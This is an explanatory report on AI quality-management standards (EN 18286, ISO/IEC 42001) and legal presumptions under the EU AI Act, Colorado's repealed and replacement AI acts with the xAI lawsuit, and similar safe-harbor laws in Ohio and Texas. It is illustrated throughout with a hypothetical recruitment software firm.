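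The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. If CEN and CENELEC need longer, the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it, as it did in 2025.

### Who decides questions of fundamental rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this procedure in July 2025. It objected that private committees dominated by large companies were writing rules that affect fundamental rights, and that the public could not see who sat on them or what they discussed.

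The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her letter to the Commission, she accepted part of the premise, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad choices about the design and use of high-risk systems, as well as technical ones.

In a standard on bias, for example, the drafters may have to decide which groups a company must compare and how large a difference calls for action. If they require tests by age and sex but not by disability, disabled applicants lack a protection that others have. If they set no limit on the difference, the recruitment firm still chooses its own, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. Elected legislators do not make these choices, though the Commission reviews the result and the Parliament can object to it.

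It is hard to check how far industry dominates JTC 21. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But an independent expert may be a consultant to technology companies, and the complainant demanded that consultants name their clients. The Commission has no official figures of its own. Commission staff can see on the committee's online platform which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs the expert.

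The Commission also argued that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to adopting the whole rule, but not to the complainant's demand that employers' names be disclosed, which would not have removed anyone from the committee.

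Other interests are also represented in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on the quality management standard. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness and helps produce the *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reports on the committee's work to the public. Small EU grants help pay for this participation. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, and the consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

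### Access to the standards and the committee's papers

The dispute over secrecy centres on two rulings of the Court of Justice. In one, *James Elliott Construction*, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, and that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail. In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. The Commission replied to her that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the standards bodies decide the technical content.

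In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people should have free access to the law.

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that EN 18286 is still on sale. But the Commission accepts that a standard it cites becomes part of EU law, and that it must disclose such standards. A job applicant who wants to read EN 18286 has therefore had a strong case for a free copy since 14 October 2026. The applicant would have to request it and might have to wait. Corporate Europe Observatory requested papers about JTC 21 on 12 May 2025 and was refused on 28 August.

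CEN and CENELEC share working documents, such as drafts, minutes and lists of participants, only with the bodies that take part. When experts use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct also bars them from revealing who else was present, unless those people consent. The Commission argues that *Public.Resource.Org* does not cover these documents because they have no legal effect, and that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, Anjinho took the more cautious view that the Court had not decided the question.

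The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures, and made a series of suggestions.

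The Ombudsman cleared the Commission of mishandling its own role but did not establish that JTC 21 has a fair balance of members. Because the Ombudsman's remit is the EU's institutions, it cannot order CEN and CENELEC to publish anything. The public enquiry remains an outsider's main chance to change a draft standard before it acquires legal force, but under the October 2025 decision, JTC 21 may leave even a well-founded comment for the next edition.

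## Why the EU cited EN 18286 and not ISO/IEC 42001

The recruitment firm now holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It could meet every clause of that standard and still breach Article 17 of the AI Act, for instance by having no procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A presumption of conformity makes sense only if following the standard normally means obeying the law, so the EU needed a different standard for Article 17.

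Timing explains part of the mismatch, since ISO/IEC 42001 came out before EU legislators had adopted the Act. In May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that the standard did not fully align with the Act's final text, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 from scratch instead of adapting ISO/IEC 42001. Willy Tadema, an AI governance consultant in the Dutch government who also works on the European standards, said in the interview *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have* that nearly 400 experts contributed and dealt with more than 4,000 comments.

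### The organisation and the product

Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare the two standards in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a webinar for the British standards body BSI. They say ISO/IEC 42001 concerns whether an organisation governs its development and use of AI responsibly, while EN 18286 concerns whether a provider's quality management system ensures that each AI system complies with the Act throughout its life.

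An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether the recruitment firm has a sound procedure for testing age bias and generally follows it, but an authority enforcing the AI Act can demand evidence that a particular version of the ranking software is lawful. The firm also left its unfinished chat tool out of the certificate's scope, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows. If it later sells that tool in the EU for evaluating candidates, the tool will normally be a high-risk system, and Article 17 will apply to it whatever the certificate covers.

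*Article 17* of the EU AI Act lists 13 aspects that a quality management system must include, from a strategy for regulatory compliance to a statement of who is responsible for what. Naderi and colleagues found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that corresponds to the compliance strategy, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. They did find controls for data management, but an organisation can leave out a control if it gives a reason. According to adamleonsmith, a harmonised standard can't offer that choice because it must not leave providers to make arbitrary decisions.

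A company using ISO/IEC 42001 could close most of these gaps by making compliance with the AI Act one of its objectives, including all 38 controls and writing the missing procedures itself. But its certificate would look much like one issued to a competitor that had done none of this, so an authority could not infer compliance from the certificate.

The two standards also differ on whose risks count. Tadema explains that under EN 18286, risk means harm to people's health and safety or interference with their fundamental rights. Product safety law doesn't let organisations weigh risks against their own objectives and risk appetite, as some are used to doing. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers effects on people, but it lets organisations weigh risks this way.

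### Quality as compliance

In ordinary quality management, a product is good if it meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, instead defines quality as a set of characteristics "that fulfils regulatory requirements". A note adds that this includes the legal protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The published text may differ in detail, but Tadema describes it as giving quality the same meaning.

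Under EN 18286, the quality of software depends on whether it meets the law, not on its speed, its looks or how much customers like it. Software that cut a week of reading CVs to an hour would still be of poor quality if it unlawfully disadvantaged older applicants, even if employers loved it.

This definition makes the standard less useful to companies that Article 17 does not bind. Naderi and colleagues reviewed the clauses for a provider with no high-risk systems and judged that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of them, that about 37% needed reinterpretation, and that the remaining 16% or so, the regulatory core, had no content left. The final text is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service, according to the catalogue of the Estonian standards body, EVS (2026). A bank that has only bought a chatbot for customer questions will probably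 get more from ISO/IEC 42001.

### What EN 18286 keeps

The recruitment firm does not have to start again. According to notes in the draft, the clauses on top management, policy, objectives and corrective action are modified versions of those in ISO/IEC 42001. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for leadership, planning, staff, documents and performance reviews. Their employer sells audits against ISO/IEC 42001, so it has a reason to present the two standards as complementary, but Tadema also thinks a mature AI management system gives a company a head start.

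The firm can therefore keep its chart of responsibilities, document control system and yearly management review. It should rewrite its AI policy to include a commitment to meet the Act's requirements.

The draft is less demanding than ISO/IEC 42001 in one respect. It mentions internal audits as a source of information for reviews but does not require them. The firm would do well to continue them anyway, since an internal audit found the two releases that went out without an age test.

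CEN and CENELEC also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that its requirements match those of the 2023 international edition. The letters "EN" show that the European bodies have adopted a standard, but they don't bring a presumption of conformity, and the Commission has not cited this standard in the Official Journal. The EVS catalogue (2026) lists no EU law for EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 but lists the AI Act for EN 18286. The recruitment firm would therefore gain nothing under the Act by upgrading its certificate to the "European version".

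### What the firm must add

The draft requires a written compliance strategy covering each of the Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For each requirement, the provider may rely on a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution. It must justify choosing either of the last two with objective evidence.

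The Commission has so far cited only EN 18286, so the firm has to show for itself that it meets almost all of these requirements. For human oversight, the firm might require recruiters to open a sample of low-ranked CVs before they reject anyone, and keep evidence that this catches mistakes. The strategy also has to identify the right conformity assessment procedure, which for hiring software is self-assessment.

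For each system, the firm must translate the law into requirements that its engineers can test. CEN-CENELEC requires them to be complete, unambiguous and consistent with one another. For example, the firm could turn the Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy into a rule that the same CV always scores within two points of its first result. It could also require every release to meet its minimum ratio of 0.8 between older and younger applicants.

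The draft of EN 18286 requires test plans to include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result, and other people must be able to reproduce the tests. The draft does not set the limits itself, so EN 18286 is still a process standard, although it applies the process to each product. A provider can satisfy the clause on test plans with a weak limit, and an authority would then have to challenge that limit under other articles of the Act.

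The firm must also finish validating each version before releasing it, even when the change is small. It has blocked untested releases since its internal audit, so it only needs to extend that block to versions that haven't passed the new tests.

The draft's clause on consultation says only that providers "should consider" it, and in a standard "should" marks a recommendation. An example describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" when a provider develops recruitment software, but that provider could skip consultation and still conform.

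The firm's existing control on data quality covers only part of what Article 17 requires. The firm now needs procedures for collecting, labelling, storing, filtering and retaining data, among other operations. Labelling, for example, needs a procedure because the firm trains its model on past hiring decisions, and someone has to decide whether a successful applicant is one whom an employer hired or one who did well in the job. The draft also requires a method for destroying or archiving unneeded data when the firm retires a system.

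Each system needs a technical file with detailed evidence for auditors and authorities. The firm must be able to link every version of the software to its documents and to the employers that received it. Employers also need instructions for use, which should warn them about jobs for which the firm has never tested the ranking, such as nursing. A warning may not be enough, because the firm must also account for misuse it can reasonably foresee, and a hospital that has bought the software may well use it for nursing jobs.

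The draft requires the firm to set criteria for choosing the company that supplies its language model, monitor that company's performance and check that the model meets the firm's requirements. A firm of 60 people may have little influence over a large model developer, but it can at least test each new version before switching to it and, if the contract allows, keep the old version running.

**Monitoring after sale.** The monitoring system must operate from the day the software goes on the market until nobody uses it. The firm can see its own scores but not whom the employers reject. If a provider needs its customers' help to detect problems, the draft requires it to include in the instructions for use any monitoring requirements necessary to reduce risk. The firm could ask employers to report each quarter how many applicants from each age group they interviewed. It would also have to define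 what counts as a breach, such as a single serious complaint or a ratio that stays below 0.8 for a month.

**Reporting serious incidents.** A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last is the most likely kind for hiring software. Suppose an update gives almost every applicant over 55 a score near zero, and three hospitals use the scores for a month before anyone notices. The firm must investigate whether its software caused the problem. Under the draft, it must report the incident immediately once it has established a causal link or considers one reasonably plausible, and within 15 days at the latest. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

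The hospitals are more likely than the firm to notice such a problem, so the firm also needs a procedure that lets them report it and stop using the software. The firm should then check whether the fault affects its other products.

### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA of EN 18286 matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. Under the October 2025 draft, a provider gains a presumption of conformity only for the provisions in the annex and only within the standard's scope. The table groups the annex's rows from that draft, and a provider should check them against the published edition.

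| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Coverage in the draft Annex ZA |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Drawing up technical documentation and keeping it up to date | Covered |
| Article 17(1), opening sentence | Having a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act | Covered only as far as Article 17 covers the obligations |
| Article 17(1)(a) to (f) and (h) to (m) | Strategy, design, testing, data, monitoring, incident procedures, records, staff and other aspects | Covered |
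| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management system | Covered only if the system complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(2) | Adjusting the system to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 17(3) and (4) | Providers that other EU laws already regulate, including banks | No entry |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | Covered |

Without the condition on the opening sentence, a provider might argue that following EN 18286 gives a presumption of compliance with the whole Act, because Article 17 requires a quality management system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation". BSI's sales page comes close to that claim by describing the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", so buyers are better off relying on the annex.

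To rely fully on EN 18286, the recruitment firm must show that its risk management system complies with Article 9. The standard for such systems, prEN 18228, was still a draft in July 2026. Until the Commission cites it, the firm has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

Annex ZA omits Article 17(2), which lets a provider adjust its quality management system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour and protection that the Act requires. The omission matters to small companies. If the recruitment firm has so few engineers that one employee writes, runs and approves a test, it cannot cite Annex ZA as proof that this is proportionate.

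Article 17(3) lets companies such as medical device makers build what Article 17 requires into the quality systems they already have under other EU law. Article 17(4) lets banks and other financial institutions satisfy most of Article 17 by following existing rules on their internal governance, but not the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Both paragraphs therefore leave little for a quality management standard to specify.

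### The problem with Article 40

Article 40(1), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in "Section 2 of this Chapter". Section 2 covers the AI system, including the rules on data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 is in Section 3, which sets out the duties of providers and others. On a literal reading, EN 18286 would therefore give a presumption for only one entry in Annex ZA, the first sentence of Article 11(1).

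The draft standard has the same problem. It defines the Act's essential requirements as those in Section 2, but its Annex ZA provides for a presumption of conformity with "essential requirements" that are mostly in Section 3.

There is a reasonable case for the literal reading. Article 40(1) expressly extends the presumption to the obligations of providers of general-purpose models, so legislators knew how to include such duties when they wanted to. The same distinction appears in Article 41, on the European Commission's common specifications, which makes a drafting error less likely.

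But other parts of the Act support a broader reading. Article 17(4) refers to the harmonised standards in Article 40 as part of how financial institutions can meet the duty to have a quality management system. Article 40(2), as amended in 2026, requires the Commission to request standards that support a presumption of conformity with Sections 2 and 3 together. Recital 121, as reproduced on the legal site Springlex (2024), describes standards as a way to ensure compliance with "this Regulation", without limiting them to one section. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles. The literal reading would also leave the Commission's citation of EN 18286 with almost no effect.

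A court would therefore probably accept that the presumption covers Article 17, though the wording leaves room for dispute. If the court adopted the literal reading instead, the practical effect on the recruitment firm would be modest. The firm would have to prove that its quality management system was adequate, but it could offer as evidence its compliance with a standard that the Commission had requested, assessed and cited. An authority would need a good reason to reject that evidence.

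### What an authority could still challenge

The Act treats a sound management system and a lawful product as separate matters. When a notified body assesses a biometric system under Annex VII, it checks the provider's quality management system against Article 17 and examines the product's technical documentation. It can approve the management system and still refuse a certificate for the product. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

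The recruitment firm assesses itself, so it may not face such questions until after it has sold the software. Suppose that in 2028 it follows EN 18286, and the Spanish authority opens an investigation after complaints from older applicants. Even if the firm has a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the authority could challenge:

- whether the firm really followed the standard, for example if it cannot produce the age test for a particular release
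- whether its risk management system meets Article 9
- whether its training data, accuracy and human oversight meet Articles 10, 14 and 15
- whether the technical file contains enough evidence, since the presumption covers only the first sentence of Article 11(1)
- whether it reported an incident on time, since Annex ZA covers the reporting procedures and not each report
- whether it simplified its procedures more than its size justified

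Of these, Tadema expects proof to cause the most trouble. In her experience, organisations find it harder to prove they did the work than to do it.

The firm's treatment of older applicants is also open to challenge under discrimination law. The software's ratio of 0.88 in the last age test is above the firm's minimum, but an authority need not accept that minimum. Tadema describes a stricter approach in NTA 8047, a Dutch technical agreement on profiling algorithms that government bodies use. If a test shows that an apparently neutral rule particularly disadvantages a protected group, the body must conclude that the rule is discriminatory unless there is an objective justification for it. An authority that took the same approach to hiring software would want to know why the remaining gap exists and whether the job requires it. The firm's file records who accepted the gap but does not yet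 contain a justification.

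## Colorado's safe harbor, which was repealed before it applied

Suppose some employers that buy the recruitment firm's software are in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, named both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF, so the firm's work on them could have helped it directly in a legal dispute. But a company could follow both documents faithfully and still have no defense, so the phrase "safe harbor" overstates the protection.

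### One kind of harm

The act's main duties concerned algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disadvantages people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. The duties applied to high-risk systems. A system could be high-risk if it was involved in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care, education, insurance, legal services or essential government services.

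The recruitment firm would have been a developer under the act, and the employers using its software would have been deployers. If the firm also ranked its own job applicants, it would have been both.

Nothing in the act addressed mass-casualty harm. If a developer's frontier model had helped someone make a biological weapon, that would not have breached any duty in the act. The act also left companies free to research and test a system before release, except under real-world conditions. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework cover many kinds of risk, but Colorado's legislators used them only to deal with discrimination.

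### Three provisions that commentary often merges

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. In a case brought by the attorney general, a company gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if it had complied with the section of the act that applied to it and with any rules from the attorney general.

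That section required a developer to give customers documents on the system's uses, training data, limits and testing, and to publish a summary. A developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination also had to tell the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days. None of these duties referred to a standard. The recruitment firm would not have needed its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to keep the presumption, and could have lost the presumption by missing the 90-day deadline even while certified.

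The two documents did matter for the deployer's risk management program, but only as a guide to whether it was reasonable. A hospital could therefore have had a reasonable program without consulting ISO/IEC 42001, and certification would not have guaranteed one, since the certificate might, for instance, have left out the software the hospital used for hiring. The law exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees, but the recruitment firm, with 60, would have needed a program if it ranked its own applicants.

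Colorado's affirmative defense required a company to find the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), or an internal review, and then to cure it. The company also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with a framework.

The defense had stricter wording on frameworks than the clause on the deployer's program. The program clause listed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 "or" another framework, but the defense's first option was the NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001. A company that followed only one of those two would have had to argue that it qualified under the second option, which covered other recognised frameworks at least substantially equivalent to the act's requirements. The third option was a framework designated by the attorney general.

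### What the recruitment firm would have had to prove

Suppose one of the two untested releases found by the firm's internal audit had recommended older applicants at half the rate of younger ones, and an employer in Denver had used it for six weeks. The attorney general sues, arguing that a careful developer would have tested the release first.

The firm would first have to show how it found the violation. Its audit is an internal review, so it meets this condition. The defense would have failed if the firm had learned of the problem from a newspaper or the attorney general.

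Next, the firm would have had to show that it had cured the violation, although the act did not define a cure. The firm could easily have replaced the faulty release, but that would not have helped applicants whom the employer had already rejected. The attorney general could have argued that the firm should at least have ranked them again and asked the employer to reconsider. The firm would also have had to report the discrimination within 90 days, so it might have given the attorney general the evidence for a case against it.

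Proving compliance with the frameworks would probably have been the hardest part. The certificate would have helped with ISO/IEC 42001 if its scope included the ranking software, but the act did not treat a certificate as conclusive. Users of the NIST framework may choose which subcategories to apply, so it is unclear what "compliance" with it would have meant. The attorney general could have demanded evidence on every subcategory or accepted a written profile with reasons for the omissions. The act let the attorney general settle such questions by rule.

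The attorney general could also have argued that the missing age tests violated ISO/IEC 42001. But the defense required a company to be "otherwise" in compliance, which suggests that a lapse the company had cured would not count against it. If cured lapses did count, the defense would hardly ever have succeeded.

Even if the firm proved all of this, the defense would have protected it only in a case brought by the attorney general. A rejected applicant could still have sued the firm under existing discrimination law.

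### Delay and federal pressure

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations in May 2024 and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

Attorney General Philip Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, also had doubts. In May 2025 he, Polis and other Colorado politicians asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027, according to Cole's local news article *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. That August Weiser called the act "really problematic". At a special session, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 without changing its substance.

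In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 added to the pressure by directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also singled out Colorado's act as an example of excessive regulation.

On 17 March 2026 a working group backed by Polis proposed a replacement, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. This was three weeks before anyone sued over the act, so the lawsuit may have hurried legislators along, but it didn't start the move to replace it. Polis and Weiser had wanted changes well before the executive order.

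### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. It made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, an online case record. Its central argument was about free speech. xAI said that choosing training data, writing a model's instructions and limiting its answers are editorial judgments, and that Colorado was forcing it to build the state's views on fairness into Grok. It also objected that the act would bind a company with no offices in Colorado.

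The free speech argument overstates the act's scope. Apart from a duty to tell people they were dealing with AI, the act would have applied to Grok only where it played a substantial part in a consequential decision, such as an employer's choice of whom to interview. It would not have governed Grok's answer to someone merely curious about racial justice.

The United States joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, the first time the Justice Department had joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to the National Law Review. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which limits how governments may treat people differently by race, sex and other characteristics. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, yet exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.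 It argued that a company could prevent unintentional differences only by taking race or sex into account when it built its model.

The recruitment firm's repair of its software shows why that argument is disputable. The firm used applicants' ages to find the gap, but fixed it by stopping the software from considering anyone's graduation year, not by adding points to older applicants' scores. The Justice Department could reply that the firm still made the change because of its effect on one group, an objection that carries more constitutional weight for race than for age. Colorado could have answered that the act covered only "unlawful" differences, which companies already had to avoid. The exemption for diversity was harder to defend because it benefited only some groups.

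No court has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause that both sides had requested. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement, within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. Attorney General Weiser may not investigate or sue over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

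As worded, the order also protects companies other than xAI, so the attorney general cannot act against the recruitment firm either. The cut-off depends on when a violation happens, so he could not wait for the ruling and then sue over an earlier violation unless the court changed the order.

### The 2026 act

Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure.

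| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes, with a rebuttable presumption | No |
| Deployer's risk management program | Required, with some exemptions | Not required |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial changes, with some exemptions | Not required |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, with types and sources of data | The software's role within 30 days, with more detail on request |
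| Human review after an adverse decision | Generally, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Defense based on a framework | Yes, after finding and curing a violation | No |
| Notice and time to cure before a lawsuit | None | 60 days in many cases, until 2030 |

The recruitment firm must give employers a description of the software's intended and harmful uses, its training data and its known limits, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. It must tell them about significant updates and keep its records for at least three years. Following the standards still saves it some work, because much of this is already in its files, including the warning that it has never tested the ranking on nurses' CVs.

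A rejected applicant can ask the employer for a review by a trained person with the power to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider the available evidence, such as the CV, and must not simply accept the software's score.

The act also clarifies that applicants can sue developers as well as employers under state discrimination law. If the firm sold its software for ranking applicants and an employer used it that way, a court would divide liability between them according to fault. The firm can't escape its share through a contract that makes the employer pay for the firm's mistakes. Its test records might help show it was less at fault, but the act gives its certificate no special weight.

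The 2024 act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but the clause that repeals it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties may have been in force since June. Lawyers generally treat the old act as never having taken effect, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* does. On either reading, the safe harbor has protected nobody, because a company could use the presumption or the defense only if the attorney general sued it, and the court order stopped him from suing.

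### No safe harbor remains

The 2026 act mentions neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001, nor any other AI risk management framework, but some commentators still tell companies that following either document protects them in Colorado. A company can get a statutory defense based on NIST's work only under other laws, such as Texas's.

Two provisions of the new law resemble a safe harbor, but neither depends on following a voluntary standard. The 60-day cure period protects companies that fix a violation, though the attorney general decides whether a cure is possible and doesn't have to offer the period to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Lenders and insurers can meet some or all of their duties by complying with certain other laws.

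The presumption in the attorney general's draft rules concerns whether software "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the act applies. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants that presumption narrowed (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The other main subjects of the August draft were disclosures, human review and the duties of companies that adapt other developers' systems, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

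The final rules could still mention a standard, perhaps as an example of good practice. But the attorney general can make rules only to implement and clarify the act, so he would struggle to justify one that restored a defense the legislature removed.

### Arguments over the repeal

Taft reports that supporters of the change said the 2024 act would be expensive to follow and would drive technology companies away from Colorado. Nobody enforced the act, so there is no record of what it would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, said in March that the working group was trying to keep the important parts of the policy.

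The best argument against the repeal is that the state gave up prevention. The 2024 act would have required many employers to look for discrimination at least once a year, whether or not anyone complained. Under the new act, an applicant learns that software played a part in a rejection and can ask for a review. A 58-year-old applicant can use that review to correct a mistake about her own career, but she can't tell from one rejection whether the software recommends older people less often. Someone has to compare the results for many applicants, and the new act doesn't require the recruitment firm or its customers to do so.

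The change also weakened companies' incentive to look for their own violations. The old defense protected a company only if it had found the violation through its own efforts. Under the new act, a company can wait for the attorney general's notice and then fix the problem within 60 days.

Still, the 2024 act might have achieved little in practice. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and Weiser thought it needed fixing. The lawsuit challenged the act's duty to prevent discrimination and its exemption for diversity, not its use of NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Once legislators removed the duty of care, the presumption of reasonable care had no purpose.

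### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised version on 6 October. At a hearing on 26 October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups including EPIC, which campaigns on privacy, wanted stronger rules.

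The Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date companies must comply with them. Weiser's office kept the January date but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general in future cases. The court order gives companies firmer protection for now.

The 2026 act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. If he adopts the final rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to request its injunction, and the court will need time to decide. The recruitment firm's duties will have begun by then, but the attorney general will not be able to punish it for breaking them.

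The lawsuit was still on hold in mid-November 2026. xAI may amend its complaint to challenge the new act, although that act drops the duty of care and the exemption for diversity. Federal officials have continued to cite the old law. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already voted to repeal.

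## Other American laws that give weight to standards and audits

In 2018, before Colorado adopted its now-repealed defense, Ohio created a similar one for companies that follow a recognised security framework but still lose people's data. Texas and Montana have since written AI frameworks into their statutes. In 2026, California and Virginia passed laws about the auditors who check AI companies.

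### Ohio's defense for data breaches

Ohio's Data Protection Act, Senate Bill 220, took effect in November 2018. It gives companies an affirmative defense against tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) that poor security led to a breach of personal information. To qualify, a company must have a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a framework listed in the act, and must comply with that program. The listed frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information security standards. Companies subject to certain federal security rules, such as hospitals, can rely on those rules instead.

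Suppose a thief copies 40,000 CVs from the recruitment firm, and applicants in Ohio sue. The firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not give it the defense, because the act's list covers cybersecurity standards, not AI management standards. But if the firm also followed ISO/IEC 27001 and could prove it, the negligence claims would fail, even if a judge thought a more careful firm would have encrypted the files. Employers could still sue for breach of contract, because the defense covers only tort claims. The act adjusts the required program to a company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data, so a firm of 60 people does not need the same security as a bank.

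Ohio's defense is easier to plan for than Colorado's would have been, because it depends only on what the company did before the breach. Colorado would have required a company to find and cure its violation before it could use the defense. A company that ignores the frameworks does not violate Ohio's act, but it faces the ordinary law of negligence.

Utah (2021) and Iowa (2023) adopted similar defenses. Utah withholds its defense from a company that knew of a threat and failed to act on it in a reasonable time. Laws in Connecticut (2021) and Texas (2025) protect a company that follows a framework only from punitive damages, and the Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee applied the idea to its privacy law, using NIST's Privacy Framework. Florida's legislature passed a bill of this kind in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, objecting that it would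 encourage companies to do the minimum.

It is hard to tell whether DeSantis was right, because the Ohio defense has rarely appeared in published court decisions in its eight years. One likely reason is that a company has to prove its security program with evidence, which usually comes late in a lawsuit, and most data-breach suits settle or fail before then. The defense may still lower settlements, but the parties rarely explain how they reached a figure.

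There is also little public evidence on whether the law improved security. Companies seldom disclose which framework they follow, and a company in Ohio may hold data on people in every state, so a simple comparison of breach rates between states would reveal little. The spread of the Ohio model shows that legislators like it but is weak evidence that it works.

### Texas: a defense for companies that find their own violations

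The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, House Bill 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its prohibitions depend on intent. A company may not develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group or to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The act also bans systems built solely to violate constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material. Government agencies face further limits, including a ban on social scoring.

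Under the Texas act, a difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. The recruitment firm's first test, in which older applicants did worse, would therefore not have established a violation, even if the firm had done nothing about the gap. The act also does not apply to a developer whose frontier model helps someone build a weapon, unless the developer intended that kind of use.

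The NIST framework appears in a defense. A court may not find a company liable if the company discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk management framework

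The framework matters only to the last item, so following NIST does not in itself make a company safe in Texas, though people often summarize the law that way. A company that finds a violation through testing can use the defense without following any framework. Following the profile provides no defense if the company never discovers the violation.

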